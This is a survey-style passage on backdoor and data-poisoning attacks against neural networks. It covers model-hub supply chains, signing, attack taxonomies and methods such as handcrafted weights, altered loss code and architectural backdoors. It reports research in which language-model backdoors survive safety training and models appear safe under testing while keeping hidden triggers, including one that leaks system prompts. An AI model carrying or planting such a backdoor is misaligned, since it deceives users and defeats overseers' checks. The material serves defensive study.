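The abstract by Gu and colleagues gives an average accuracy drop of 25%, which describes the strengthened network with k = 20, not the original attack. The figure seems to be the difference between the honest network's 70.2% accuracy on triggered signs and the strengthened network's 45.1%. The paper reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but the drop is 4.4 points when compared with the honest network. Users might not notice it, since they would have no honest network for comparison. Without the strengthening, the backdoored network did better on clean signs than the honest one,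 so a user who tested both would have chosen the backdoored one.

### The Caffe Model Zoo

A backdoor that survives retraining is useful to an attacker only if the attacker can get people to download the model containing it. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained models. It was a wiki listing 39 models. Each entry usually led to a short page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a SHA1 hash and a link to the weights on another server. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file almost certainly changes it. Users can therefore check whether they have the same file by computing the hash of their download and comparing it with the published one.

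The simplest attack was to edit the wiki, either to add a backdoored model or to point an existing entry at a page the attacker controlled. That page could list a correct hash for the backdoored file, so checking the hash would not help. The attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file during an unencrypted download. The hash would then no longer match, but users would find out only if they checked it.

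Gu and colleagues found evidence that users did not check the hashes of the models they downloaded. The published hash for Network in Network, a well-known model, did not match the downloaded file. The model's page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 pages listed no hash. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) later repeated that figure in its entry on supply chain attacks.

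Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arose because the page's author updated the model and forgot to update the hash. The author had changed the hash once, but neither the old nor the new one matched the file. The audit found no sign that anyone had swapped a model, but it shows that someone could have done so without much risk of discovery. Caffe's own download script checked hashes correctly, so the danger was mainly to people who downloaded the weights by hand. Other scripts converted Caffe models for use in TensorFlow, Keras and several other frameworks, so a bad model could have spread well beyond Caffe's users.

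Gu and colleagues recommend that users get pretrained models from trusted sources, over channels that protect the file in transit, and that repositories require digital signatures. They also call for research on detecting backdoors. One idea is to look for parts of a network that never become active during validation and inspect what those parts do.

### What a signature proves

To sign a model, the publisher computes its hash and signs the hash with a private key. The user computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key. A signature is safer than a hash posted on a web page, because an attacker who can edit the page can replace both the model and the hash, but can't make a valid signature without the private key.

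Meiklejohn and colleagues use Sigstore, a signing system from open-source software, so that publishers don't have to look after keys for years. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate that typically lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where publishers can check for signatures they did not make. Signing an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds on a large server. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing the hash.

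A valid signature shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. That protects the user from a hacked repository or a file swapped during download. It doesn't protect against a publisher who planted the backdoor, or who unknowingly trained the model on data that someone else had poisoned. In the outsourced training attack, the trainer is the attacker and would willingly sign the result. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature alone does not show "what a model actually does or how it was produced".

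Proving that training was honest is much harder. Cryptographers have built systems that can prove, without revealing the data, that a trainer ran a given algorithm on a given dataset, but Meiklejohn and colleagues know of none that is practical for large models. Even with a perfect proof, a model correctly trained on poisoned data would pass. The group proposes a more modest system, in which trainers commit to their dataset and can later prove whether a particular item was in it. This could help in a copyright dispute, where the claimant knows which work to ask about, but a user worried about a backdoor doesn't know which poisoned example to ask about.

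### How far signing has spread

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each set of changes to a model, known as a commit. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) counted signed commits in 2023 for models with at least five commits. About 1,240 of 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. Unsigned commits can sit between signed ones, so even a valid signature covers only some of the changes to a model.

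On Maven Central, a Java software repository that requires signatures, 97.1% of files were signed. Neither news of major attacks nor new government guidance visibly affected signing at any of the four repositories. The comparison supports Gu and colleagues' advice that repositories should require signatures, since merely offering them achieved almost nothing.

Better signing tools became available in April 2025, when engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced a stable signing library in Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They developed it within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* explains how to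 check the signatures on its Granite models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted the standard, but describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype.

Large companies have begun to sign their own releases, but this falls short of a public hub requiring a signature from everyone who uploads. The signer may also be a distributor rather than the model's developer. NVIDIA's catalogue marks Meta's Llama 3.1 as signed, and users check that signature against NVIDIA's certificate. This confirms that the file is the one NVIDIA published, but users still have to trust that NVIDIA received it intact from Meta. The signature format may eventually cover more of the supply chain, as OpenSSF plans to add details such as the sources of the training data.

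### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Since a signature cannot rule out a backdoor, users still need to know whether they can remove one by retraining. Early results were mixed. Liu, Xie and Srivastava nearly removed their trojan by retraining on clean digits, while the traffic sign backdoor survived in layers that the user had not retrained. Retraining every layer does not guarantee removal either. If none of the new examples contains the trigger, retraining does not directly correct the model's response to it, and the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes.

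The best-known result for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with standard safety training. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three methods they tried:

- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers;
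- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer;
- adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them in that way.

In some cases adversarial training made the backdoor harder to detect. The models learned to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the testers' inputs but kept the backdoor. A developer who saw only the good behaviour would wrongly conclude that the training had removed it.

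Other backdoors are more fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative earlier attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of ordinary fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who can act only before the model's release and does not know what users will later train it to do. Its attack, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger's words so that learning the backdoor and learning a clean task change the model's parameters in similar directions. Later training on clean data should then do less to undo the backdoor. Techniques that stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks also helped backdoors last, which makes sense because the backdoor is also something the model learned earlier.

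A backdoor that only partly survives fine-tuning can still be useful to an attacker who can send unlimited requests, even if most of them fail. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is to reveal the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before users talk to it. The researchers planted the backdoor during training on programming tasks and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news articles was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so a standard accuracy test would have given the user no reason to suspect a backdoor.

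Researchers have also begun to study agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) looks at programming agents that learn first from clean examples and then from rewards for completing tasks. The hidden behaviour is a harmful use of a tool. The attacker refines a model that already has a backdoor, making the backdoor stronger and more compatible with later clean training while keeping the same trigger. The test in *Sleeper Agents* instead rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

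How much of a backdoor survives further training depends on which layers the user retrains, what the new data contain and whether the attacker prepared for retraining, so these results do not give a single survival rate. Further training may well weaken a backdoor, but users who do not know the trigger cannot measure how much of it remains.

### Malicious code in model files

News reports about "malicious models" usually concern a different danger, which is that loading a model file can run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers, and a computer that opens such a file may carry out those instructions. The attack works even if the model has learned nothing unusual and never sees a trigger. Geigel's trojan also ran code on the victim's machine, but it hid the payload in the weights and used an input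 to set it off.

| | Learned backdoor | Malicious code in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Where it is | In the weights | In instructions stored with the weights |
| When it acts | When an input carries the trigger | When the user loads the model |
| Effect | Wrong or harmful output | Anything a program can do on that machine |
| Does a file format that stores only numbers prevent it? | No | Yes, for code that runs on loading |

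People have repeatedly found malicious code in public repositories. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that a three-month scan of a copy of Hugging Face run by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Of the 91 models, 76 used pickle or a related format, and 15 used a Keras feature that lets a model include custom code. Refusing to open pickle-based formats would have ruled out more than 55% of the models on the site. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a separate search that found over a hundred cases of malware on Hugging Face, and the security company JFrog (2026) reports nearly 500 malicious models there. The searches may have found some of the same files and probably used different definitions, so the rising numbers do not show how fast the problem is growing.

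*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared several model repositories and found that only Hugging Face had active, documented security checks. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and dangerous pickle instructions, with help from outside companies including JFrog, and labels a model "Safe" if the scans find nothing. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely on more restricted file formats. PyTorch Hub had no protection of its own and ran whatever Python code a model's repository contained.

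Among the incidents that Meiklejohn and colleagues describe, the closest to a learned backdoor is a language model that gave false information on chosen topics, which researchers had uploaded as a demonstration. The ByteDance case was a real attack on training, but their account mentions no trigger. The malicious models documented outside research therefore contained harmful code rather than a planted trigger.

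That is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the scans check for suspicious instructions and could not have found a learned backdoor, which contains none. A model with a learned backdoor could carry the "Safe" label and a valid signature from the person who planted the backdoor.

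## Is a backdoor a kind of poisoning?

An attacker can plant a learned backdoor by slipping a few bad images into someone else's training set, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues, or by training the model themselves, as in the attack by Gu and colleagues. The first method is data poisoning under any definition. Whether the second is also poisoning depends on how broadly the word is defined, and researchers who survey these attacks define it differently.

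In 2017, Chen and colleagues used the term "backdoor poisoning attack," in which "backdoor" names the attacker's goal and "poisoning" names one means of achieving it. They also mentioned another means, in which an insider changes the model's parameters or architecture directly. In this usage, neither backdoor nor poisoning is a kind of the other. Most later surveys still put the two words in a single classification scheme and had to decide how they relate.

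### Three positions

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, treat backdoors as poisoning. Their table classifies attacks by what the attacker can manipulate (training data or test data) and what the attacker wants to breach (integrity, availability or privacy). They class attacks through the training data as poisoning, and describe backdoor and trojaning attacks as poisoning attacks on integrity that researchers had recently begun to study in deep networks under new names. They define an integrity attack as one that causes misclassifications without disturbing the system's normal operation, which fits a backdoor better than the Berkeley group's two-class definition did.

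The row for poisoning in that table is headed "Training data", but the accompanying text also includes manipulation of the trained model. This matters because Biggio and Roli describe backdoor attackers as people who alter pretrained networks and publish them for others to reuse, and who therefore may never touch the victim's data.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and divided poisoning into three kinds. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the model's error on clean inputs generally, targeted poisoning makes it misclassify a specific set of clean inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify inputs that carry a trigger. They count an attack as poisoning if the attacker tampers with the training data or gains some control over the learning process, so a dishonest trainer qualifies. But in their table of attacks, only backdoor attacks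 involve an attacker who runs the training. Indiscriminate poisoning would make no sense for that attacker, because the user would reject an inaccurate model.

*Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, uses narrower terms. It defines data poisoning as inserting malicious training data, and model poisoning as tampering directly with the model or its training program. The guide calls backdoor poisoning "a specialized subset of targeted poisoning" because the attack affects only specific inputs, and adds that others often treat it separately because it needs a trigger. This claim is narrower than Biggio and Roli's because it covers only backdoors that an attacker plants through data.

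Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, treat backdoors as a separate class of attack. They say that poisoning, as researchers conventionally understand it, lowers a model's accuracy on clean inputs and does not target a particular class. A backdoor preserves that accuracy and usually sends triggered inputs to a class the attacker chose. They add that data poisoning happens during data collection or preparation, whereas a backdoor can enter at any stage except testing. They accept that data poisoning can plant a backdoor, but list six routes in all: the code of a machine learning framework, an outsourced trainer, a pretrained model, collected data, training shared among several parties, and tampering after deployment.

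Other researchers describe backdoors and poisoning as overlapping categories. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang et al., 2020) separates backdoor attacks that use poisoned data from those that do not. It also divides data poisoning into a "classical" kind, which makes the model perform badly on new inputs in general, and an "advanced" kind, which makes it fail only on particular inputs. Poisoning therefore does not always create a backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) discusses both as threats to datasets and separates them by when the attacker acts. "Training-only" attacks need no access to test inputs, while a backdoor attacker plants the backdoor during training and activates it later.

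In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) divide poisoning into "backdoor" and "triggerless" attacks, which seems to make backdoors a subset of poisoning. But they chose to study only attacks that modify data, and they note that in other work the attacker controls the whole training process, so their position is harder to classify.

Counting surveys on each side would not settle much, because the papers overlap in authorship. Biggio and Roli also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. Goldblum and Schwarzschild worked on both *Dataset Security* and *Just How Toxic*, and Chen, who led the 2017 attack on face recognition, co-wrote *Dataset Security*. The reasons given in the papers are more useful, and one attack from 2018 is a good test of them.

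### One fish, one dog

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) wanted to make a network misclassify one particular image without altering that image. They call the attack "clean-label" because they assumed that someone other than the attacker looks at every training image and labels it correctly.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to label a certain photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog and changes its pixels slightly to produce a poisoned image p:

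p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the fish photograph, b is the original dog photograph, and f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes for an image x just before its final layer. The first term brings the poisoned image's numbers close to the fish's. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, so a person would label the poisoned image as a dog. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When the victim retrains the final layer, the layer has to place the poisoned image on the dog side of the boundary between the classes. The fish photograph has almost the same numbers, so it tends to end up on the dog side too.

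Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a pretrained image network, retraining only its final layer on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. They ran the attack 1,099 times, each with a different target image and a single poisoned image, and it succeeded every time. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Overall accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average and 0.4% at worst.

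The perfect score was partly due to the set-up. The final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it was certain to fit the poisoned image. When Shafahi and colleagues let every layer train, one poisoned image was no longer enough, because the earlier layers changed until the image's feature values resembled a dog's again. With 50 poisoned images, they reached success rates of up to 60%. They also assumed that the attacker knows the network's weights.

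Later work relaxed these conditions. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed poisoned images to work on networks the attacker has not seen. *MetaPoison* (2020) extended the approach to networks the victim trains from scratch. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the attack also worked against Google's commercial AutoML service.

### Four ways to tell them apart

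Preserved accuracy does not distinguish backdoors from poisoning, because some poisoning attacks preserve it too. Shafahi and colleagues altered the training data and barely affected accuracy, and Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody could detect such an attack from the model's overall performance. It also defeats defences that judge each training example by its effect on performance. The contrast Gao and colleagues draw is therefore between backdoors and indiscriminate poisoning. Their definitions don't cover Shafahi and colleagues' fish attack, which barely affects accuracy and uses no trigger. Their word "conventionally" partly excuses the omission, but *Poison Frogs*, which describes the attack, had appeared two years earlier. Li and colleagues avoid the gap by including a category of "advanced" poisoning. They say it exploits the same weakness as backdoors, a network's excessive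 ability to learn, while classical poisoning works because training is sensitive to small changes in the data.

A targeted goal doesn't separate backdoors from poisoning either. "Targeted" can refer to which inputs go wrong or to which wrong label they get, and Biggio and Roli avoid the ambiguity by calling the first "attack specificity" and the second "error specificity". The fish attack is targeted in both senses, because the attacker picks the input and the label it receives. One of Gu and colleagues' backdoors gave traffic signs a random wrong label, so it was untargeted in the second sense. Backdoors and targeted poisoning can each have a specific error, and a backdoor differs mainly in how the attacker picks out the inputs.

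The stage at which the attacker acts is a stronger criterion, but it supports a different conclusion from the one Gao and colleagues draw. Some backdoors are not data poisoning, because an attacker can plant one after the data are safely collected. However, backdoors and poisoning are not separate classes, because Chen and colleagues' attack is both. The criterion is also consistent with Cinà and colleagues' definition of poisoning, which includes control of training. Their definition does not cover the last of Gao and colleagues' routes, in which an attacker changes a model after deployment, because they describe poisoning as happening at training time.

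Researchers disagree about the stage at which the best-known attack occurs. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker trains the network for the user, and Cinà and colleagues list the attack that way. Li and colleagues describe its final step as releasing a poisoned dataset for victims to train their own models on, though they add that the attack could happen in other settings. The same triggered images would work in either case, but a security team would face different events. Releasing a dataset gets malicious examples into the victim's data, whereas an attacker who trains the network makes the examples privately and the victim sees only the finished weights. "Poisoning" can mean getting malicious examples into the victim's data or just training on them, and the surveys rarely make clear which meaning is intended.

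The best way to distinguish backdoors from other poisoning attacks is that a backdoor needs a trigger in the test input. Shafahi and colleagues use this criterion to separate their own attack from the backdoors of 2017, which they say share a shortcoming with evasion attacks because someone has to modify the input at test time. They give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can send messages that end up in the filter's training data but can't edit what the competitor writes, so targeted poisoning might help where a backdoor would not.

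A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary feature of a picture, such as a car being green or having racing stripes, rather than something the attacker adds. Li and colleagues describe these "semantic" backdoors, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues first studied. Anyone's photograph of a striped car can set off the hidden behaviour. Goldblum and colleagues define a backdoor as involving an attack on both training and testing, but semantic backdoors fit this definition badly because the attacker may do nothing at test time. A better criterion is whether the hidden behaviour depends on a property that the attacker chose and that new inputs can share.

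### A photograph as a key

Chen and colleagues' attack with a single photograph shows how narrow the gap can be. In this attack, Σ(k), the set of inputs that the attacker can make from the key k, contains the photograph and versions of it with faint noise.

If the noise is reduced to zero, Σ(k) shrinks to a single image, and the attacker simply adds that image to the training set under a false name. Shafahi and colleagues call this a "one-shot" attack and treat it as the easy version of targeted poisoning, available to anyone who controls the labels. Chen and colleagues call the attack a backdoor when the noise is small, but no particular amount of noise separates the two categories. Shafahi and colleagues also use the terms loosely, writing that their fish gains a "backdoor" into the dog class.

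The remaining difference is who supplies the input. Chen and colleagues' attacker presents the photograph to the system, whereas the retailer targets an email that somebody else will send. This difference matters in practice, but it concerns the attacker's circumstances, and the two models could have identical weights.

The number of inputs an attack affects does not settle whether a backdoor is a kind of poisoning. Schwarzschild and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks usually target every image with the trigger, while triggerless attacks target one image. They call this difference "not essential" because someone could design a triggerless attack for a whole collection of images. They do find a practical difference between targeting one image and targeting many. In their tests, flipping the target image horizontally reduced the success rate of the *Poison Frogs* method from 92% to 7%.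 An attack tied to one exact image may fail on another picture of the same object, and a trigger is meant to overcome this limitation.

### Testing both kinds together

Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to compare backdoor and triggerless attacks under the same conditions, which earlier papers had not done. They began with four methods in settings close to those of the original papers:

- **Feature collision** is the method from *Poison Frogs*.
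- **Convex polytope**, from Zhu and colleagues, surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the network's internal numbers, in the hope that the network will give the whole region one label.
- **Clean-label backdoor**, by Turner and colleagues, first distorts correctly labelled images so that their natural features are harder to learn from, then adds a small patch. The network comes to rely on the patch.
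- **Hidden trigger backdoor**, by Saha and colleagues, produces training images with no visible patch. Their internal numbers match those of an image that has one.

In these settings the success rates were 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% respectively. They fell sharply under ordinary training practices. With a more common optimiser and randomly flipped and cropped images, feature collision dropped to 51% and convex polytope to 19%. The hidden trigger backdoor fell to 18% on a more widely used type of network.

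Attack success also depended on the size of the training set, even when the share of poisoned images was fixed at 1%. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that researchers should not compare attacks by the percentage of data poisoned. Souly and colleagues reached a similar view about language models four years later.

The benchmark also includes two newer triggerless methods. Bullseye Polytope refines the polytope idea by keeping the target at the centre of the poisoned images. Witches' Brew chooses poisoned images that push the network's weights in the direction the attacker wants during training. Every method could change each pixel value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and backdoor attacks could use any patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Results were averaged over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and classes. The transfer learning test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small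 pictures in ten classes, used 2,500 training images, 25 of them poisoned. The test that trained networks from scratch used 500 poisoned images.

| Method | Trigger? | Transfer learning, attacker has the network | Transfer learning, attacker lacks the network | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | No | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | No | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
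| Bullseye Polytope | No | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | No | Not tested | Not tested | 26.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | Yes | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Whether an attack used a trigger did not consistently predict how well it worked. The triggerless methods did clearly better than the backdoors when the attacker had the network, but against an unfamiliar network all five methods tested succeeded between 6.5% and 9.5% of the time. When the network was trained from scratch, the two backdoors did about as badly as three of the triggerless methods, and the gap between Witches' Brew and the other triggerless methods was far larger than any gap between the two families. On a second image set, TinyImageNet, neither backdoor succeeded more than 3% of the time in any test, while Bullseye Polytope reached 100% in transfer learning with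 a known network and 44% in training from scratch.

The formulas are better evidence than the scores that the two attacks are related. Within the benchmark's limit on pixel changes, the feature collision attacker looks for an image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², where t is the target image. The hidden trigger attacker minimises the same expression, but t is an image with the patch on it. Schwarzschild and colleagues call the hidden trigger attack the backdoor analogue of feature collision. At least for this pair, targeted poisoning and a backdoor are the same procedure applied to different images.

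Backdoors and poisoning look related in this benchmark partly because every attack it tests works by changing a limited number of training images. The comparison can't show how backdoors planted in other ways relate to poisoning. Chen and colleagues could put opaque glasses on a face and choose its label. The benchmark rules out such visible changes, so its low scores don't show that backdoors are weak in general.

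### Two questions instead of one

An attack may or may not use poisoned data, and it may or may not use a trigger, which gives four combinations. "Poisoned data" here means malicious training examples, whether the attacker inserts them into the victim's dataset or trains a model on them privately.

| | Trigger | No trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned data** | Faces with a chosen pair of glasses, labelled as the target (Chen and colleagues) | A dog photograph that makes the network misread one fish (Shafahi and colleagues) |
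| **No poisoned data** | Flipping selected bits of the stored weights (Rakin and colleagues) | Altering the training program so that the model memorises private data and may leak it (Kiribuchi and colleagues) |

Li and colleagues cite the bit-flipping attack as a backdoor that needs no poisoned data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the altered training program as a typical case of model poisoning.

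The surveys group the attacks in this table differently. Kiribuchi and colleagues class the upper row as data poisoning and the lower row as model poisoning, which would divide backdoors between the two classes. Gao and colleagues class the left column as backdoors. Biggio and Roli define poisoning broadly enough to include both attacks on the left and the fish attack. All of them could accept the table, so they seem to disagree less about how the attacks work than about what to call them.

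Poisoning does not always lower a model's accuracy, so accuracy cannot be used to distinguish it from a backdoor attack. Some backdoors are created without poisoned data, so not all of them are data poisoning in the narrow sense. Backdoor attacks and targeted poisoning attacks can also use nearly the same method, so there is no clean division between the two categories.

Whether "poisoning" should include dishonest trainers and edited weights depends on who will use the classification. Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families, one of which removes harmful examples before training. A team that assembles training data can use that defence against both the glasses and the poisoned dog, so it helps to list them under one heading. A company that downloads a finished model has no training data to clean. It might inspect the model, try to reconstruct a trigger, or filter suspicious inputs.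 Reconstructing a trigger works only if there is one, and it makes little difference whether the trigger came from poisoned data or edited weights, so a separate entry for backdoors is more useful to that company.

The definition of poisoning can also affect which attack counts as the first of its kind. *MetaPoison* claims the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained from scratch. But in 2018 Turner and colleagues had already tested their clean-label backdoor on a network trained from scratch, and it succeeded 86% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated one of the original settings. The claim therefore holds only if a clean-label backdoor does not count as clean-label poisoning.

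## Which backdoors need no poisoned data?

Gao and colleagues list six points of attack, and only one of them, data collection, requires the attacker to poison the victim's dataset.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Is poisoned data necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Code poisoning | Alters a machine learning library or other training code | Not in the user's dataset, though the altered code may create triggered examples as it runs |
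| Outsourcing | Trains the model for the user | No, although trainers can use it |
| Pretrained model | Publishes a backdoored model, or an altered copy of somebody else's | No, although publishers can use it |
| Data collection | Supplies examples to people who are building a dataset | Yes |
| Collaborative learning | Joins a group that trains one model together, each member on private data | No, because the attacker can alter the update sent to the server |
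| Post-deployment | Changes a model that is already in use | No |

In collaborative learning, a single manipulated update can plant a backdoor. Gao and colleagues describe an attack in which one participant, in one round, gave the shared model a backdoor that immediately worked every time but faded as the other participants continued training.

The list sorts attacks by the attacker's point of access, so one entry can cover several methods. For example, a dishonest trainer can train the model on triggered images, as Gu and colleagues did, or add the backdoor by editing the weights directly. Whether an attack needs poisoned data also depends on what counts as poisoned data. Some attacks leave the user's dataset clean but still involve training on triggered examples, either on the attacker's computer or during the user's own training run.

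### An extra module

Gu and colleagues ruled out attackers who add a second network to recognise the trigger. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) built such a network in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*. The added network has only 32 neurons and takes a patch of 4 by 4 pixels as input. It responds to 4,368 patterns that resemble tiny QR codes and outputs zeros for anything else. A final layer combines the outputs of both networks and gives the added network more weight, so the added network determines the label when it responds and the original network determines it otherwise.

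The attacker must be able to add neurons and connections to the model, but needs no training data and does not change the original weights. Tang and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate and no loss of accuracy on the original task. The attacker can also give every label its own trigger.

"An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks" describes a "training-free" attack that inserts a small module into an existing network. The original network isn't retrained, but the module is trained on the trigger patterns, and on random patches of images so that it stays inactive when there is no trigger. The attacker can train the module before choosing a victim, and the same module fits most networks. This hardly counts as data poisoning, since nobody adds anything to the data for the victim's task.

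The module is named TrojanNet. Guo and colleagues gave the same name to a different attack, in which a secret key rearranges a network's weights so that the network performs another task. According to Gao and colleagues, malicious software can hold the key, so the attack may not need a trigger in the input.

### Weights set by hand

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) describes an attack that keeps a trained network's architecture and edits its weights directly. A trained network contains neurons that respond to arbitrary patterns but have little influence on its answers. The attacker makes some of these neurons respond strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else, then strengthens their connection to the target label. The Purdue group's 2018 attack also started from a finished model, but it retrained some layers on pictures stamped with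 the trigger. Hong and colleagues use triggered images only to measure how neurons respond, and do no training.

The attacker needs full access to the weights and between 50 and 250 sample inputs. Across four image datasets, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, 50 samples were enough for a 100% success rate, while an attacker using poisoned data needed at least 1,000 for a similar result. However, for the CIFAR-10 and face recognition models in their main results, Hong and colleagues adjusted the trigger pattern to suit the network rather than choosing it freely.

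Evidence conflicts on how long handcrafted backdoors last. Hong and colleagues trained their models for five more passes over clean data from the same task. The attack success rate fell by at most about 11%, compared with 16% for backdoors from poisoned data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues retrained classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass, whereas a BadNets backdoor faded slowly.

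Differences between the two tests could explain this. Hong and colleagues set the weights so that further training on clean data would barely change them, and they kept the same task. The version Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested was weaker than BadNets to begin with, at least on CIFAR-10, where the model still classified 19.6% of triggered images correctly, compared with 10.1% for BadNets. A handcrafted backdoor can apparently survive further training on the same task, but it was removed in the only one of these tests that moved the model to a new task.

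Hong and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor is an objective and that poisoning is one way to achieve it. Chen and colleagues had implied this with the term "backdoor poisoning attack", but handcrafted backdoors are better evidence. They work about as well as backdoors learned from poisoned data, even though the model never trains on an example containing the trigger. This is hard to reconcile with classifying all backdoors as data poisoning.

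### Altered training code

Users who train their own models on trusted data can still end up with a backdoor if someone has tampered with the training code. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes an attack that alters the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. During training, the altered code creates versions of the incoming examples that contain the trigger, gives them the attacker's labels and adds the model's error on them to the loss. The model then learns the backdoor along with its intended task.

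The attack is called "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker has to know roughly what the model is for but cannot adjust anything later, so the attack code has to balance the model's intended task and the backdoor task.

On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the model scored 65.3% on clean images with or without the backdoor. It labelled 99% of triggered images as "hen", the label that the researchers had picked at random. Other versions did more than force one wrong label:

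- A model that counts the faces in a photograph also identified four particular people when a certain pixel was switched off. It was right 62% of the time.
- A model that rates film reviews called 98% of reviews positive if they mentioned the director Ed Wood. Since ordinary reviewers write his name, the attacker doesn't have to add the trigger.

Filtering the dataset would not find the triggered examples, but the model still trains on them, so this attack is data poisoning only in the broader sense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested a defence that limits how much unusual examples can influence training. It worked against an attacker who poisoned 1% of the data, but the altered code still succeeded 99% of the time, because it changed the loss in every batch of examples and so its influence was no longer unusual.

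A careful reader of the code could find the attack, but in the three popular libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the automatic tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. They propose publishing a signed record of the calculations in normal training and comparing it with the actual calculations at every step. Learning a second task would add extra branches to the actual calculations. This defense requires an expert to check the original record, and it fails if the attacker can alter that record.

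### Backdoors in the architecture

A user can remove any backdoor stored in a network's supplied weights by retraining it from random ones. Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the backdoor in the architecture instead. They add a connection that takes the original image straight to a late stage of the network, past most of the learned layers. A fixed calculation on this connection gives roughly zero for an ordinary image, but if the image contains a small checkerboard, it gives a number large enough to swamp the network's normal signals. The calculation has no learned weights, so retraining does not remove it.

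Users could introduce such an architecture by copying open-source code, as many routinely do. To test whether backdoors would survive retraining, Bober-Irizar and colleagues took backdoored models, reset all the weights and trained them on photographs of 12 celebrities. The checkerboard trigger still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor to random guessing, but the BadNets and handcrafted backdoors no longer worked.

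In one example, the trigger made the retrained model identify everybody as Will Smith, but the attacker could not have chosen him, because the attacker does not know what weights the user's training will produce and this design treats all output classes alike. A backdoor with a chosen target would need an architecture that connects differently to different classes.

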